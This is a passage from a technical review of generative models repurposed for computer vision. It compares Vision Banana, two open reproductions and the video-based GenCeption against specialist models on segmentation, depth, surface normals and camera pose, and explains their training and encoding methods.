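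Vision Banana's lead on Cityscapes is clear, although a model trained on the dataset still scores far higher. Its lead in depth estimation depends on one of the four shared datasets, DIODE-Indoor, where it scored 0.917 against 0.838 for Depth Anything 3, a specialist geometry model. Depth Anything 3 scored higher on NYU, which shows indoor rooms (0.963 against 0.948), and on KITTI, a driving dataset (0.953 against 0.915), while Vision Banana did slightly better on ETH3D. Without DIODE-Indoor, Depth Anything 3 would have the higher average, 0.944 against 0.933.

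On nuScenes, another driving dataset, Vision Banana's delta-1 fell to 0.643, compared with 0.840 for the specialist model UniK3D. Its average relative error was only a little worse, 21.9% against 18.9%, so many of its predictions probably fell just outside the 25% limit. The comparison does not include VGGT-Ω, which led SpatialArena's ranking of geometric models later in the year.

The result for normals supports image generation because the strongest rival, Lotus-2, is itself an image generator that its developers converted into a specialist. The comparison is therefore between two ways of adapting a generator, and Vision Banana has the advantage of also doing other tasks. But it is not the best on every dataset. On NYUv2, its mean error was 17.8°, against 16.4° for the specialist DSINE.

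### How much of the score is Gemini's

Two of the segmentation results depend on separate Gemini models. SA-Co/Gold contains 168,000 image-phrase pairs, and in most of them the named object is absent from the image. Gabeur and colleagues did not train Vision Banana to return an empty mask, so they first asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether the object was visible and used Vision Banana only when the answer was yes.

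This division of labour explains most of the lead over other zero-shot models. The benchmark's main score, cgF1, multiplies mask quality on images that contain the object by a measure of how well the system detects whether the object is present. On mask quality, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and the detector DINO-X 55.2. On detecting presence, Gemini scored 0.84 and DINO-X 0.38. If DINO-X had used Gemini to detect presence, its overall score would have been about 46 (55.2 × 0.84), close to Vision Banana's 47.5. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models would also benefit from being paired with a model like Gemini.

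SAM 3 reaches 54.1 on this benchmark without a partner, but it was trained on SA-Co data. Part of its advantage may come from learning how the dataset's annotators draw masks, because Vision Banana's masks are often a little tighter than the reference masks, which lowers its score. Vision Banana also made errors that clearly don't come from annotation style. It merged several post boxes into one object, and when the phrase was "the crowd", it separated the people.

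Questions in ReasonSeg imply an object without naming it, for example by asking where to throw away leftover food. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description, and Vision Banana segmented whatever the description named. SAM 3 was also paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing Vision Banana's score of 79.3 with SAM 3's 77.0 is reasonably fair, but both scores are for systems that include a large language model.

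### What Nano Banana Pro could do before tuning

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the internal representations needed for vision and that tuning only unlocked them. They report no scores for the untuned model, which would be the most direct evidence.

Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, supplied some of them. They prompted image generators without tuning them and scored the pictures on 500 random examples from each of 11 benchmarks. For segmentation, the prompt asked for the target in white and everything else in black. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg, without a separate model to rewrite the questions, and 67.1 on RefCOCOg. Vision Banana's scores of 79.3 and 73.8 are only moderately higher, though differences in prompts, samples and decoding make the exact gaps uncertain.

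Nano Banana Pro also scored 55.9 on segmenting manga drawings, compared with 18.0 for the best pipeline built on SAM 3. Training sets rarely contain masks of manga, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. The segmentation evidence therefore strongly supports the unlocking claim.

Nano Banana Pro is weaker in geometry. Even after Di and colleagues rescaled and shifted its depth maps to fit the true depths, it had a relative error of 12.3% on NYUv2, compared with 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. Vision Banana reached 8.1% on the harder test of predicting depth without this correction. The untuned generators' surface normal maps looked plausible but were wrong.

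Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, came to a different conclusion about normals. They found that FireRed-Image-Edit, an open image editor, had a mean error of 17.69° on NYUv2 without tuning, nearly the same as Vision Banana's 17.78°. The disagreement probably comes from how the normal maps were decoded. A normal map can assign its three directions to the colour channels in 48 ways. Liu and colleagues chose the one that best fitted five sample images, while Di and colleagues held every model to a single convention. Some editors therefore seem to represent surface direction well enough but do not follow the requested colour code, a problem that light tuning can fix.

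Even this result may not come from generation alone. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026), which also studies untuned editors, cautions that the web-scale training data of FireRed and Qwen-Image-Edit may already contain masks and depth maps. For Qwen, Di and colleagues cite a technical report that lists depth estimation among the model's instruction-tuning examples. They measured a depth error of 5.6% after alignment for Qwen-Image-Edit on NYUv2, while Liu and colleagues measured 17.6% for the same version, also after alignment. This threefold difference is a good reason not to rank untuned generators by such numbers.

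The open editors were much weaker at segmentation. The best one Liu and colleagues tested scored 25.7 on Cityscapes, even though their prompts named only the classes present in each image. Vision Banana scored 69.9 with all 19 classes in the prompt.

### Two open versions

Google has not released Vision Banana or its base model, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment. In November 2026, two independent groups tried the same idea with open generators and public data, and both called the result Open Vision Banana.

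*Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza et al., 2026) fine-tuned the entire diffusion transformer of FLUX.2 Klein, an image generator with versions of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main models were trained on a pool of 2.1 million pairs that excluded the benchmarks' own data. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of 192 examples, or about 19 million examples including repeats. Only 28% of these examples were ordinary image generation, editing or reconstruction, so the mix was nearly the reverse of Google's, which added a little vision data to a large amount of image generation.

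For *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-Image-2.1, which pairs a 7-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that reads the instruction. They froze both models and trained one low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, for all the tasks. The adapter was trained on 3.2 million examples, of which 35% were for depth, 60% for three kinds of segmentation and 5% for image editing. Before this training, Lin and colleagues had already merged two adapters from earlier vision training into the generator.

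The table shows Jadon and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model and two versions of Lin and colleagues' model from different points in the same training run.

| Test | Vision Banana | Jadon and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, balanced version | Lin and colleagues' depth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 69.9 | 65.6; 73.9 with 20 votes | 35.5 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCOg (cumulative IoU) | 73.8 | 57.4 | 51.8 | 48.1 |
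| ReasonSeg (average IoU) | 79.3, rewritten questions | 67.1, rewritten questions | 43.1, original questions | 33.3, original questions |
| SA-Co/Gold (cgF1) | 47.5 | 36.0; 37.4 with 11 votes | – | – |
| NYUv2 depth in metres (delta-1) | 0.948 | – | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| NYUv2 depth after alignment (delta-1) | – | 0.974 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| NYUv2 normals (mean error) | 17.8° | 19.9° | – | – |

Jadon and colleagues surpassed Vision Banana on Cityscapes only by running the open model 20 times per image, with different class colours each time, and taking a majority vote for each pixel. With a single run, which is how Gabeur and colleagues describe using Vision Banana, it was about four points behind. The gaps were larger on the other segmentation tests. Jadon and colleagues narrowed them with a second set of models trained on more data, including RefCOCOg's training data but none from SA-Co. The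 9-billion-parameter version scored 69.2 on RefCOCOg, which is no longer zero-shot transfer, and 39.6 on SA-Co/Gold with 11 votes.

The voting result shows that the model outlined most regions well but painted many of them in the wrong class's colour. When Jadon and colleagues gave each connected region the model had painted its correct class label, the single-run Cityscapes score rose from 65.4 to 85.9. The model also learned the outlines first. After an eighth of the training, the corrected score was already 83.6, while the ordinary score was 51.1 and still rising. Much of the later training therefore went into matching names to colours.

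A related experiment shows that a generator can easily learn the format too narrowly. When Jadon and colleagues gave each class a fixed colour in training, a test model scored 53.9 with those colours but 7.1 with new ones, because it had memorised the colours and ignored the prompt. Choosing new colours for every training image solved the problem.

### Depth without a stable scale

Neither open version reproduces Vision Banana's metric depth. Jadon and colleagues did not attempt it. Their final models draw relative depth in greyscale, which they scored after alignment. In a shorter experiment, they trained a model with Google's path through the colour cube. After alignment, it was no more accurate than greyscale (6.2% relative error against 6.1%).

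Lin and colleagues kept the colour path and tried to predict depth in metres. Their model's predictions were within 25% of the true distance for only 50% of NYUv2 pixels. The model got relative distances nearly right but the overall scale wrong. Multiplying each depth map by a single number, chosen using the true depths, raised the share of pixels within 25% to 93% on NYUv2 and from 23% to 97% on ETH3D.

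This result complicates an argument that Gabeur and colleagues make for generative models. When several answers fit an image, a network that minimises its average error tends to return a blurred compromise, and specialist models need custom losses to avoid this. A generator produces one coherent answer, and Gabeur and colleagues expect this to resolve the ambiguity of scale as well. But Lin and colleagues found that their generator produced a different scale when they changed its starting noise. Even a sharp depth map is of limited use to a robot if the distances change from run to run. Combining ten runs of an earlier, depth-heavy model raised its NYUv2 score from 0.348 to 0.516.

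The colour code can make occasional errors enormous, because the last colour step before white stands for about 410 metres and white stands for infinity. On DIODE-Indoor, a few images that decoded to extreme distances pushed that earlier model's average relative error to 687 times the true depth, compared with 0.38 times when ten runs were combined.

Lin and colleagues suggest that training does little to correct the scale, because a wrong overall hue adds only a small error to the latent the generator learns to produce. Vision Banana's scores show that a generator can learn metric scale with this code. Whether that took a better base model, better data or more training is unknown.

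### Competition between depth and segmentation

The two columns for Lin and colleagues' model also show that depth estimation improved while segmentation got worse. From 10,000 to 100,000 training updates, the metric depth score on NYUv2 rose from 0.111 to 0.485, while the Cityscapes score fell from 36.2 to 29.3. Shorter runs with different task mixtures showed the same conflict. With 75% depth data, the depth score rose by 0.21 and the RefCOCOg score fell by 7 points. With segmentation data alone, the RefCOCOg score rose by 2 points and the depth score dropped to 0.05, the lowest of all the runs.

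Averaging the weights of adapters from different stages did not help much. Lin and colleagues tried six combinations, and each was worse than the balanced version in some respect. They also found that the usual method of choosing a checkpoint by validation loss would select the wrong one, because the loss kept falling as performance on Cityscapes got worse.

A generalist backbone should not have to sacrifice one basic task for another, and this conflict is probably not inherent in the approach. Vision Banana handles both tasks with one set of weights, and so do the models that Jadon and colleagues trained by updating the whole transformer. When they used low-rank adapters instead, the results matched full training on depth and normals but trailed it by about 12 points on semantic segmentation. A small adapter may have too little capacity for all the tasks.

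But capacity cannot be the whole explanation. When Lin and colleagues trained all the weights for 10,000 steps, the RefCOCOg score fell from 49.8 to 24.1. Their run was much shorter than Jadon and colleagues' and used a different generator and data mixture, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together, they show that full training can weaken abilities as well as add them.

### How much the base model contributes

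The most direct comparison between the base models uses ReasonSeg's original questions, with no separate language model to interpret them. Before tuning, Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 and the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein scored 18.5. Training on vision tasks raised FLUX.2 Klein to 41.2, and Lin and colleagues' balanced version reached 43.1. Even after millions of training examples, both open models scored far below untuned Nano Banana Pro, Vision Banana's base model. Jadon and colleagues name the weaker perception of open base models as their main limitation, and these scores support that view.

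Much of this difference comes from understanding the language of the questions. When another model rewrote them as plain descriptions, the tuned FLUX.2 Klein's score rose from 41.2 to 67.9, only 11 points below Vision Banana. It could find a bin, for example, but often failed to recognize that the question was about one. Nano Banana Pro belongs to Google's Gemini family, and Google has not disclosed all of its training data. Its strength before tuning may owe much to language training or labelled images, so Vision Banana's results don't show that learning to generate images was enough by itself.

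The open experiments also show that tuning can do more than teach an output format. Jadon and colleagues froze their models and tested the internal features, which should hardly change if the model is only learning how to colour its answers. The features' success rate at locating objects without labels rose from 39.3% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 52.5% to 56.3% for the larger one. When they updated only the last four blocks of the transformer, the RefCOCOg score reached 12.5, compared with 44.4 when they updated all of it. For FLUX.2 Klein, at least, good segmentation required changes to earlier blocks as well.

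Even before any tuning, however, the larger FLUX.2 Klein was better than DINOv3 at matching corresponding parts of different objects, scoring 59.3% against 56.1%. Image generation therefore teaches useful visual features even in an open model of moderate size. Generators seem to differ greatly in how much more training they need to compete with specialist models.

### Whether image generation is enough

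The image generator Vision Banana is at or near specialist level in segmentation, depth and surface normals, and Jadon and colleagues' much smaller open model comes close to the specialists in relative depth. A video generator that does well on these single-photograph tasks would therefore confirm the value of generative pretraining, but it would not show that training on video had helped.

Vision Banana needs far more computation than a small specialist model, as Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge. Di and colleagues measured the difference for an open image generator, Qwen-Image-Edit, which processed 1.5 images per minute, while the specialist Depth Anything V2 processed 828 on the same type of processor. An image generator takes dozens of denoising steps to produce one depth map, and applying it to every frame of a video would multiply that computation.

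Video might make a difference in tasks that involve time, such as following an object, recovering the camera's path or recognising an action. Gabeur and colleagues tested none of these, and they leave both video input and video generators to future work. Vision Banana takes one image at a time, and its answers might not stay consistent from frame to frame, since even the scale of a single scene can vary between runs of a similar model. To isolate the value of video, researchers would have to train an image generator and a video generator of similar size on the same labelled data, then compare them on both single-image tasks and tasks that involve time.

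## How GenCeption turns a video generator into a single-pass vision model

Unlike Vision Banana, GenCeption takes in an 81-frame clip and returns the output for every frame in one run of the network. Wang and colleagues left the underlying generator, Wan 2.1, almost unchanged. Most of the ideas behind the conversion come from earlier single-task models.

### Earlier conversions

Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, turned the image generator Stable Diffusion into a depth estimator called Marigold. They kept the VAE frozen and copied each depth map into three channels so that the encoder could process it. The denoising network received the photograph's latent alongside a noisy depth latent and learned to remove the noise from the depth latent. Fine-tuning needed only 74,000 synthetic examples and a few days on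 one graphics card.

Marigold was accurate but slow. *Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think* (Martin Garcia, Abou Zeid and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marigold's best setting, which combined ten runs of 50 steps each, took 24 seconds per image. The paper traces the apparent need for so many steps to a software bug. When a user asked for a single step, the program gave the network pure noise but the timestep for an almost finished depth map, so the network returned the noise nearly unchanged. With the right timestep, one step took 0.12 seconds and gave a relative error of 5.7% on the indoor dataset NYUv2, compared with 5.5% for the slow setting.

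A single step works here because a photograph has roughly one correct depth map, so the average of the plausible answers is close to it. Martin Garcia and colleagues then replaced the noise with zeros, fixed the timestep and trained the network directly on depth, which lowered the error to 5.2%. Training plain Stable Diffusion the same way gave an error of 5.4%, so Marigold's diffusion training had added very little.

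*DepthCrafter* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) started from a video generator instead. Its model estimates depth for up to 110 frames at once, on a common scale, in five denoising steps. *ReferEverything* (Bagchi, Bao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to GenCeption's method. It converted several video generators, including the 14-billion-parameter Wan, to segment whatever a phrase describes. Its model already ran once per clip with the timestep at its minimum, predicted the mask's latent and decoded it with the generator's VAE.

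*DICEPTION* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one image model for several tasks, including depth, segmentation and human pose. A short text prompt such as "image2depth" selected the task, but each answer took 28 steps. *THFM* (Wang, Zanfir and colleagues, 2026) processed video in a single pass and also used prompts to select the task, but only for analysing people. GenCeption, from largely the same team, extends THFM to general scenes.

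### The conversion step by step

GenCeption replaces Wan's usual 50 denoising steps with a single run of the transformer. It analyses a video as follows:

1. The VAE encoder compresses the input video into its latent, z_0.
2. The text encoder turns the task prompt into vectors.
3. The transformer receives z_0 in the place where it would normally receive noise. The timestep is always t = 0, the value that marks a noise-free input.
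4. The transformer runs once and outputs a velocity, as it does in generation.
5. The program reverses the sign of this output and treats the result as the latent of the answer.
6. The VAE decoder turns that latent into a video, such as a moving depth map.

GenCeption takes the video as input in place of the noise, so its input and output keep the shape they had in pretraining, and dense tasks need no new layers. Marigold's developers, by contrast, had to double the first layer's input channels to fit two latents. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, a 2026 paper on a similar design, describes generation and perception as differing mainly in the starting input, the sampling procedure and the readout.

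The best evidence for setting t = 0 comes from THFM. Wang and colleagues measured the error in surface normals on Hi4D, a dataset of people in close contact. The mean error was 12.3° with the timestep for a clean input (t = 0) and 13.6° with the timestep for pure noise.

Work on image models suggests that the choice of timestep is less critical. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) reports that the timestep had a negligible effect in experiments with a model called GenPercept. *MUSE* (2026) describes a successful one-step method that feeds in a clean image latent with the timestep for pure noise, and MUSE itself uses the timestep to select the task. Fine-tuning can evidently give the timestep a new meaning, so t = 0 is probably a good starting point but not a requirement.

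### Why reversing the sign helps

Wang and colleagues observed that reversing the sign of the model's output sped up GenCeption's training and improved its results. They attribute this to the reversed output being closer to the answer's latent. The same conclusion follows from the flow-matching objective.

For a clean input, the best estimate of the velocity e − z_0 is −z_0, because the noise e averages to zero. Reversing the sign gives z_0, so before any fine-tuning, an ideal network would return a copy of its input, and the decoder would reproduce the original video.

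Fine-tuning has to turn this copy into y, the latent of the answer. The squared error at the start is |y − z_0|² with the sign reversed and |y + z_0|² without the reversal. The second minus the first is 4 y·z_0, so the reversal lowers the starting error whenever y·z_0 is positive. For example, if z_0 = (0.8, −0.4) and y = (0.6, −0.1), the starting error is 0.13 with the reversal and 2.21 without it. A positive product is plausible for a depth map, which shares its outlines with the video, but the objective does not guarantee it.

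The benefit is a head start, since training could produce the same effect by flipping the signs of the final layer's weights. The real network's copy may also be rough, because Wan's pretraining rarely samples times near zero. Copying requires no knowledge of depth, so any gain GenCeption gets from pretraining must come mostly from features that the same layers learned at noisier timesteps, where the network had to infer what the clip contained.

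### Answers as three-channel video

Wan's decoder produces only colour video, so every per-pixel output must fit into three channels with values between 0 and 1. Depth maps and masks have one number per pixel, which GenCeption repeats in all three channels. Surface normals use one channel per component, as in Vision Banana. Dense human pose, which matches each pixel on a person to a point on a standard body surface, also uses all three channels.

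To represent camera pose, Wang and colleagues start from a raymap, which records the ray along which the camera sees each pixel. Each ray has three numbers for its origin and three for its direction, but the channels can hold only three of these six. They therefore put the origins in the centre of the frame and the directions around the edge. They call this a "Rothko" raymap, presumably after the painter's blocks of colour.

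The division loses little information because a full raymap is redundant. All the rays of an ordinary camera start from the same point, so the origin is the same at every pixel. The ray directions depend only on the camera's rotation and lens, so those near the edge are enough to recover the rotation. The central block changes colour when the camera changes position, and the colours around the edge change when it turns.

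For depth, Wang and colleagues first divide all the distances in a video by the scene's median depth. They then compress the result, d, with the formula

d' = clip(α log(d + 1), 0, 1)

Here "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1, and α determines how much of the range goes to nearby objects. The table shows the calculation for a street scene with a median depth of 4 metres, using the natural logarithm and two illustrative values of α.

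| Object | Distance | d | d' if α = 0.5 | d' if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 m | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Parked car | 4 m | 1 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Building | 20 m | 5 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Hill | 200 m | 50 | 1 (clipped) | 1 (clipped) |

With α = 0.5, everything beyond about 26 metres gets the same value. Lowering α to 0.3 moves this limit to about 108 metres but leaves less contrast between the person and the car.

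To recover the depth, a program inverts the formula:

d = exp(d'/α) − 1

With α = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in d' changes the building's distance by about 2.4%, the car's by 4% and the person's by 6%, so the relative error is largest at close range.

Because of the division by the median, GenCeption predicts only relative depth, whereas Vision Banana attempts distances in metres. This avoids the problem Lin and colleagues had with their open version of Vision Banana, whose depth scale changed with the starting noise. GenCeption has no starting noise, so the same clip and prompt should always produce the same depth map.

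The median is specific to each clip, however, and GenCeption's clips last only 3.4 seconds at 24 frames per second. Anyone who cuts a longer video into clips has to bring their depths to a common scale afterwards. Hu and colleagues dealt with this in DepthCrafter by overlapping neighbouring segments, starting each from the previous segment's depth and blending the shared frames.

### Keypoints as extra tokens

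Some applications, such as controlling a robot, need the coordinates of a person's joints rather than a coloured picture of them. For these sparse tasks, GenCeption adds one learnable token per frame, 81 in total, to the existing 32,760 video tokens. The added tokens gather information from the video through the transformer's attention layers. A small network then converts each added token into the joint positions for its frame.

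The transformer also needs a position for every token. Wan uses a rotary encoding, which rotates the numbers in a token by angles that depend on its time, height and width. A token that represents a whole body has no obvious height or width, so the model learns these values in training. Its time is known, but the 81 frames correspond to only 21 latent frames. Wang and colleagues therefore scale the frame numbers down to the range used in pretraining, which puts frame 40 at about position 10.

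These tokens are GenCeption's only real addition to Wan's architecture, and they cause its clearest failure. When Wang and colleagues trained keypoints jointly with the dense tasks, 3D keypoint accuracy fell severely, and performance on some dense tasks dropped too. In their main results, they report a 3D keypoint score only for a model trained on that task alone. Adding 2D and 3D keypoints to four dense tasks also raised THFM's error on surface normals from 11.0° to 13.5°.

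Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. Predicting coordinates differs from the pixel-based task used in pretraining, and the new tokens, which start untrained, may disturb attention patterns the transformer has already learned. The claim that one unchanged architecture can handle every task currently holds only for tasks whose answers can be represented as video.

### One loss for every task

GenCeption uses the squared error for every task, so there are no separate losses to balance against one another. For dense tasks, the loss compares latents:

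L = |−F(z_0, 0, c) − y|²

where F is the transformer's output for the clean latent z_0 at t = 0, c is the encoded prompt and y is the latent of the correct answer. For keypoints, it compares coordinates. Anything special about a task goes into the data, as with the division by the median depth. To add a dense task, a developer prepares a new kind of target video and decides how often it should appear in training.

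THFM's training was more complicated. Wang and colleagues first trained it for 20,000 steps with a squared error on latents, then for 10,000 more in which they decoded each prediction and compared it with the correct output pixel by pixel. This second stage had special losses for depth and surface normals, used more memory and ran more slowly, but it cut the error on surface normals from 12.3° to 11.0°.

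GenCeption drops the second stage. On the same test, its multi-task model has an error of 11.5° and its normals-only model 11.0°. The two projects used different data and task mixtures, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the loss, but they show that the simpler training works well.

ReferEverything compares the two approaches more directly, and its results favour latents. When Bagchi and colleagues switched from comparing latents to comparing pixels at the same resolution, the score fell from 61.4 to 58.4 on a standard test and from 35.8 to 31.6 on a test of changing phenomena such as smoke. Some of the gain from THFM's second stage may therefore come from the additional training itself.

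### Training on rendered people

Few real datasets have labels for all of GenCeption's tasks, so Wang and colleagues rendered most of their training data. They took 800 digital models of people, animated them with 200 recorded human motions and placed them in varied 3D scenes or in front of panoramic backdrops. They also varied the lens and the camera's path, and ended up with 7,500 videos, each showing one person. The rendering software Blender produced exact depth, surface normals and masks, and the skeletons inside the digital models gave the joint positions.

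Rendering also helps this kind of model because a rendered depth map has a value at every pixel. Depth sensors leave gaps, for example on reflective surfaces, and Ke and colleagues point out that a VAE cannot encode a depth map with missing values.

Wang and colleagues added three public synthetic datasets for depth (TartanAir, Virtual KITTI and MVS-Synth), bringing the depth data to about 8,080 videos. TartanAir also supplied camera paths. Only referring segmentation used real footage and photographs, which came from MeViS, RefCOCO and YouTube-VOS. Most of GenCeption's abilities therefore come from a small amount of synthetic data added to Wan's pretraining.

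The training ran for 15,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 960,000 examples. Training on the 7,500 rendered videos alone would repeat each one 128 times. Wang and colleagues encoded all the videos, targets and prompts in advance, so only the transformer had to run during training. Training still used 256 of Google's TPU chips. To keep training stable, they limited the size of each update and discarded batches whose gradients were extremely large.

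### How much the pretrained layers matter

To test whether the pretraining helped, Wang and colleagues copied different numbers of layers from Wan and gave the rest random starting values. With no pretrained layers, the learning curve was almost flat. Performance improved as they copied more layers.

The almost flat curve shows that the labelled data could not train the transformer from scratch, as expected for so large a network and so few videos. The steady improvement is more informative because it suggests that useful knowledge is spread through much of the network. Jadon and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image generator, where retraining only the last four blocks gave poor segmentation.

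However, random layers also destroy the near-copy of the input from which GenCeption normally starts, so part of the benefit of copying more layers could come from preserving that near-copy. The test also doesn't show that generating video is better pretraining than the alternatives, because it compares Wan's weights only with random ones.

Bagchi and colleagues found that keeping the generator's decoder also helps. When they replaced it with a new convolutional network trained to produce masks, the score fell only from 63.5 to 59.6 on a familiar kind of video, but from 40.0 to 29.4 on changing phenomena such as smoke. New components can apparently learn the training data well enough and still lose much of the generator's wider knowledge.

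### Speed and real-time use

Wang and colleagues measured how long a single TPU takes to process an 81-frame clip at 480 by 832 pixels. Subtracting the transformer's time from the total gives the time taken by the rest of the system.

| | 1.3 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 5.92 s | 10.03 s |
| Transformer | 0.96 s | 5.11 s |
| Everything else | 4.96 s | 4.92 s |
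| Frames per second | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| Memory | 15.3 GB | 42.8 GB |

Using a single pass saves a lot of computation. At these speeds, 50 passes through the transformer would take about 48 seconds for the smaller model and more than four minutes for the larger one.

Neither model keeps up with live video at 24 frames per second. The clip lasts 3.4 seconds, and the smaller model takes about 1.8 times that long to process it, while the larger one takes three times as long. A faster transformer alone would not solve this, because everything outside the transformer takes nearly 5 seconds in both models, which by itself limits the speed to about 16 frames per second. Most of that time probably goes to encoding and decoding the video, so a lighter VAE could help more than a smaller transformer. Keypoints should be faster than dense tasks because their tokens bypass the decoder.

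GenCeption would also have a delay in live use, because it processes each clip as a whole and cannot start until the last frame is recorded. With the smaller model, the output for the first frame would arrive more than 9 seconds after the camera recorded it, far too late for a robot or a car to react. Shorter clips would reduce the delay but give the model less information about the scene's motion.

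Each prompt produces one kind of output, so predicting depth, normals and a mask for the same clip requires three passes through the transformer and three decodings, although the encoded video can be reused. A conventional network with several output heads can run its shared backbone once for all three tasks.

Image-based conversions have a similar limitation. *Marigold V2* (2026) reports new best results in single-image depth estimation with a model derived from the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, but the model's backbone is too large for real-time use. At their present speed, these models are better suited to work on recorded material, such as editing film or labelling footage to train smaller, faster models.

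## GenCeption's results against specialist models

Wang and colleagues trained specialist versions of the 14-billion-parameter GenCeption, one for each task, and a generalist version for several tasks. Most of GenCeption's best scores come from the specialists, but only the generalist tests whether a single network can serve many purposes.

The table compares both with the strongest rival that Wang and colleagues list, for every scored task except referring segmentation. Lower is better throughout.

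| Task | Test | Specialists | Generalist | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | Sintel, mean error | 29.7° | 29.3° | 30.3°, Lotus-2 (12B) |
| | Hi4D, mean error | 10.99° | 11.47° | 12.14°, Sapiens (2B) |
| Depth | Sintel, AbsRel | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.145, VGGT-Ω (1B) |
| | KITTI, AbsRel | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.041, VGGT-Ω (1B) |
| | ETH3D, AbsRel | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.016, VGGT-Ω (1B) |
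| | Goliath, AbsRel | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.012, DAViD (0.34B) |
| Camera pose | Sintel, position along the path | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.057, VGGT-Ω (1B) |
| | Sintel, movement between frames | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.024, D4RT (1B) |
| | Sintel, rotation between frames | 0.464° | 0.485° | 0.126°, D4RT (1B) |
| Separating people from the background | VideoMatte, squared error | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0010, Robust Video Matting |
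| | PhotoMatte, squared error | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0009, DAViD (0.34B) |
| 3D keypoints | EMDB, mean joint error | 71.8 mm | – | 72.6 mm, GVHMR |

The specialists beat the best rival on seven of the twelve measures. The generalist does so on five of the eleven for which it has a score.

### Ahead on animation and people, behind on real scenes

Four of the specialists' seven wins come from Sintel, an animated film whose 3D files provide exact ground truth. The other three come from footage of people, who are also the subject of GenCeption's rendered training videos. KITTI and ETH3D test depth in real streets, buildings and outdoor spaces. VGGT-Ω's error is modestly lower than GenCeption's on KITTI and less than half of it on ETH3D. GenCeption trails on KITTI even though its depth training included Virtual KITTI, a rendered dataset modelled on the same street scenes.

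On Sintel depth, GenCeption has the lower average error (0.130 against 0.145), but VGGT-Ω places more pixels within 25% of the true depth (87.6% against 84.5%). VGGT-Ω probably gets more of each scene roughly right and makes larger errors on the rest. Across Sintel, KITTI and ETH3D together, VGGT-Ω is slightly ahead on both measures, and both models are ahead of D4RT.

Wang and colleagues do not describe how they rescaled GenCeption's depth maps before scoring them. The rescaling method alone can change such scores considerably, so it could account for a lead of 0.015.

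D4RT has by far the lowest camera rotation error. VGGT-Ω (0.407°) and Depth Anything 3 (0.456°) do only slightly better than GenCeption. GenCeption's error may come partly from drawing the camera's rays as colours. If it maps each component of a ray's direction from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, a rotation of 0.46° changes a colour value by at most about 0.004, or one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. A slight but consistent error in the decoded colours would therefore produce a rotation error of this size.

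### Comparing models of similar size

GenCeption has about 14 times as many parameters as VGGT-Ω, D4RT or Depth Anything 3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version is closer to them in size, but its depth results are weaker.

| Model | Parameters | Sintel | KITTI | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption, small depth specialist | 1.3B | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| VGGT-Ω | 1B | 0.145 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
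| D4RT | 1B | 0.148 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.15B | 0.201 | 0.059 | 0.028 |

VGGT-Ω and D4RT beat the small GenCeption on all three datasets, though they trained on far more labelled video. On camera movement, however, the small model matches VGGT-Ω's error along the path (0.057) and has slightly lower error between frames than D4RT (0.023 against 0.024). A video generator may therefore be an especially good starting point for recovering how a camera moves, since it must learn how a scene shifts as the viewpoint changes.

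Lotus-2 is the only competing model in the table above that allows a rough comparison between image and video generators. It starts from FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, and its surface normal error on Sintel is within about 1° of GenCeption's. The two models also differ in training data, so this gap is weak evidence that pretraining on video improves surface normal estimation.

Some of the other models in the comparison are small or old. DAViD, a model for images of people, has about one-fortieth of GenCeption's parameters and matches the specialist version of GenCeption on PhotoMatte. Robust Video Matting, a network designed to run on phones, matches the generalist version on VideoMatte. Sapiens dates from 2024, and the comparison omits its successor, Sapiens2, whose developers report better surface normals.

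### What joint training costs and gains

Replacing the specialists with a generalist raises depth error by 20% on Sintel and 19% on ETH3D, and camera trajectory error by 24%. The specialist ranks first on Sintel depth, but the generalist falls behind both VGGT-Ω and D4RT. Depth error on KITTI is unchanged, while one of the two surface normal results improves slightly and the other worsens slightly.

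Joint training improves the separation of people from the background, cutting the error on VideoMatte from 0.0027 to 0.0010. The task is to predict a soft mask, with partial values where the background shows through strands of hair. The foreground specialist trained only on rendered people, whereas the generalist also trained on real footage for referring segmentation, which may have helped it with real video. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

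The paper reports a single training length for GenCeption. If the generalist was trained no longer than each specialist, it received less training on each task than the specialists did, and longer training might recover some of the lost performance. The results therefore cannot show how much of the decline comes from conflict between tasks rather than from less training on each one.

DICEPTION, an earlier generalist that adapts a 2-billion-parameter image generator, has a depth error of 0.145 on KITTI and 0.177 on ETH3D, three to four times GenCeption's. GenCeption is seven times larger and processes whole clips instead of single images, so its lower error could have several causes. Still, GenCeption shows that one set of weights can come close to specialists in both geometry and segmentation, which DICEPTION did not achieve.

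### Why keypoints fail in joint training

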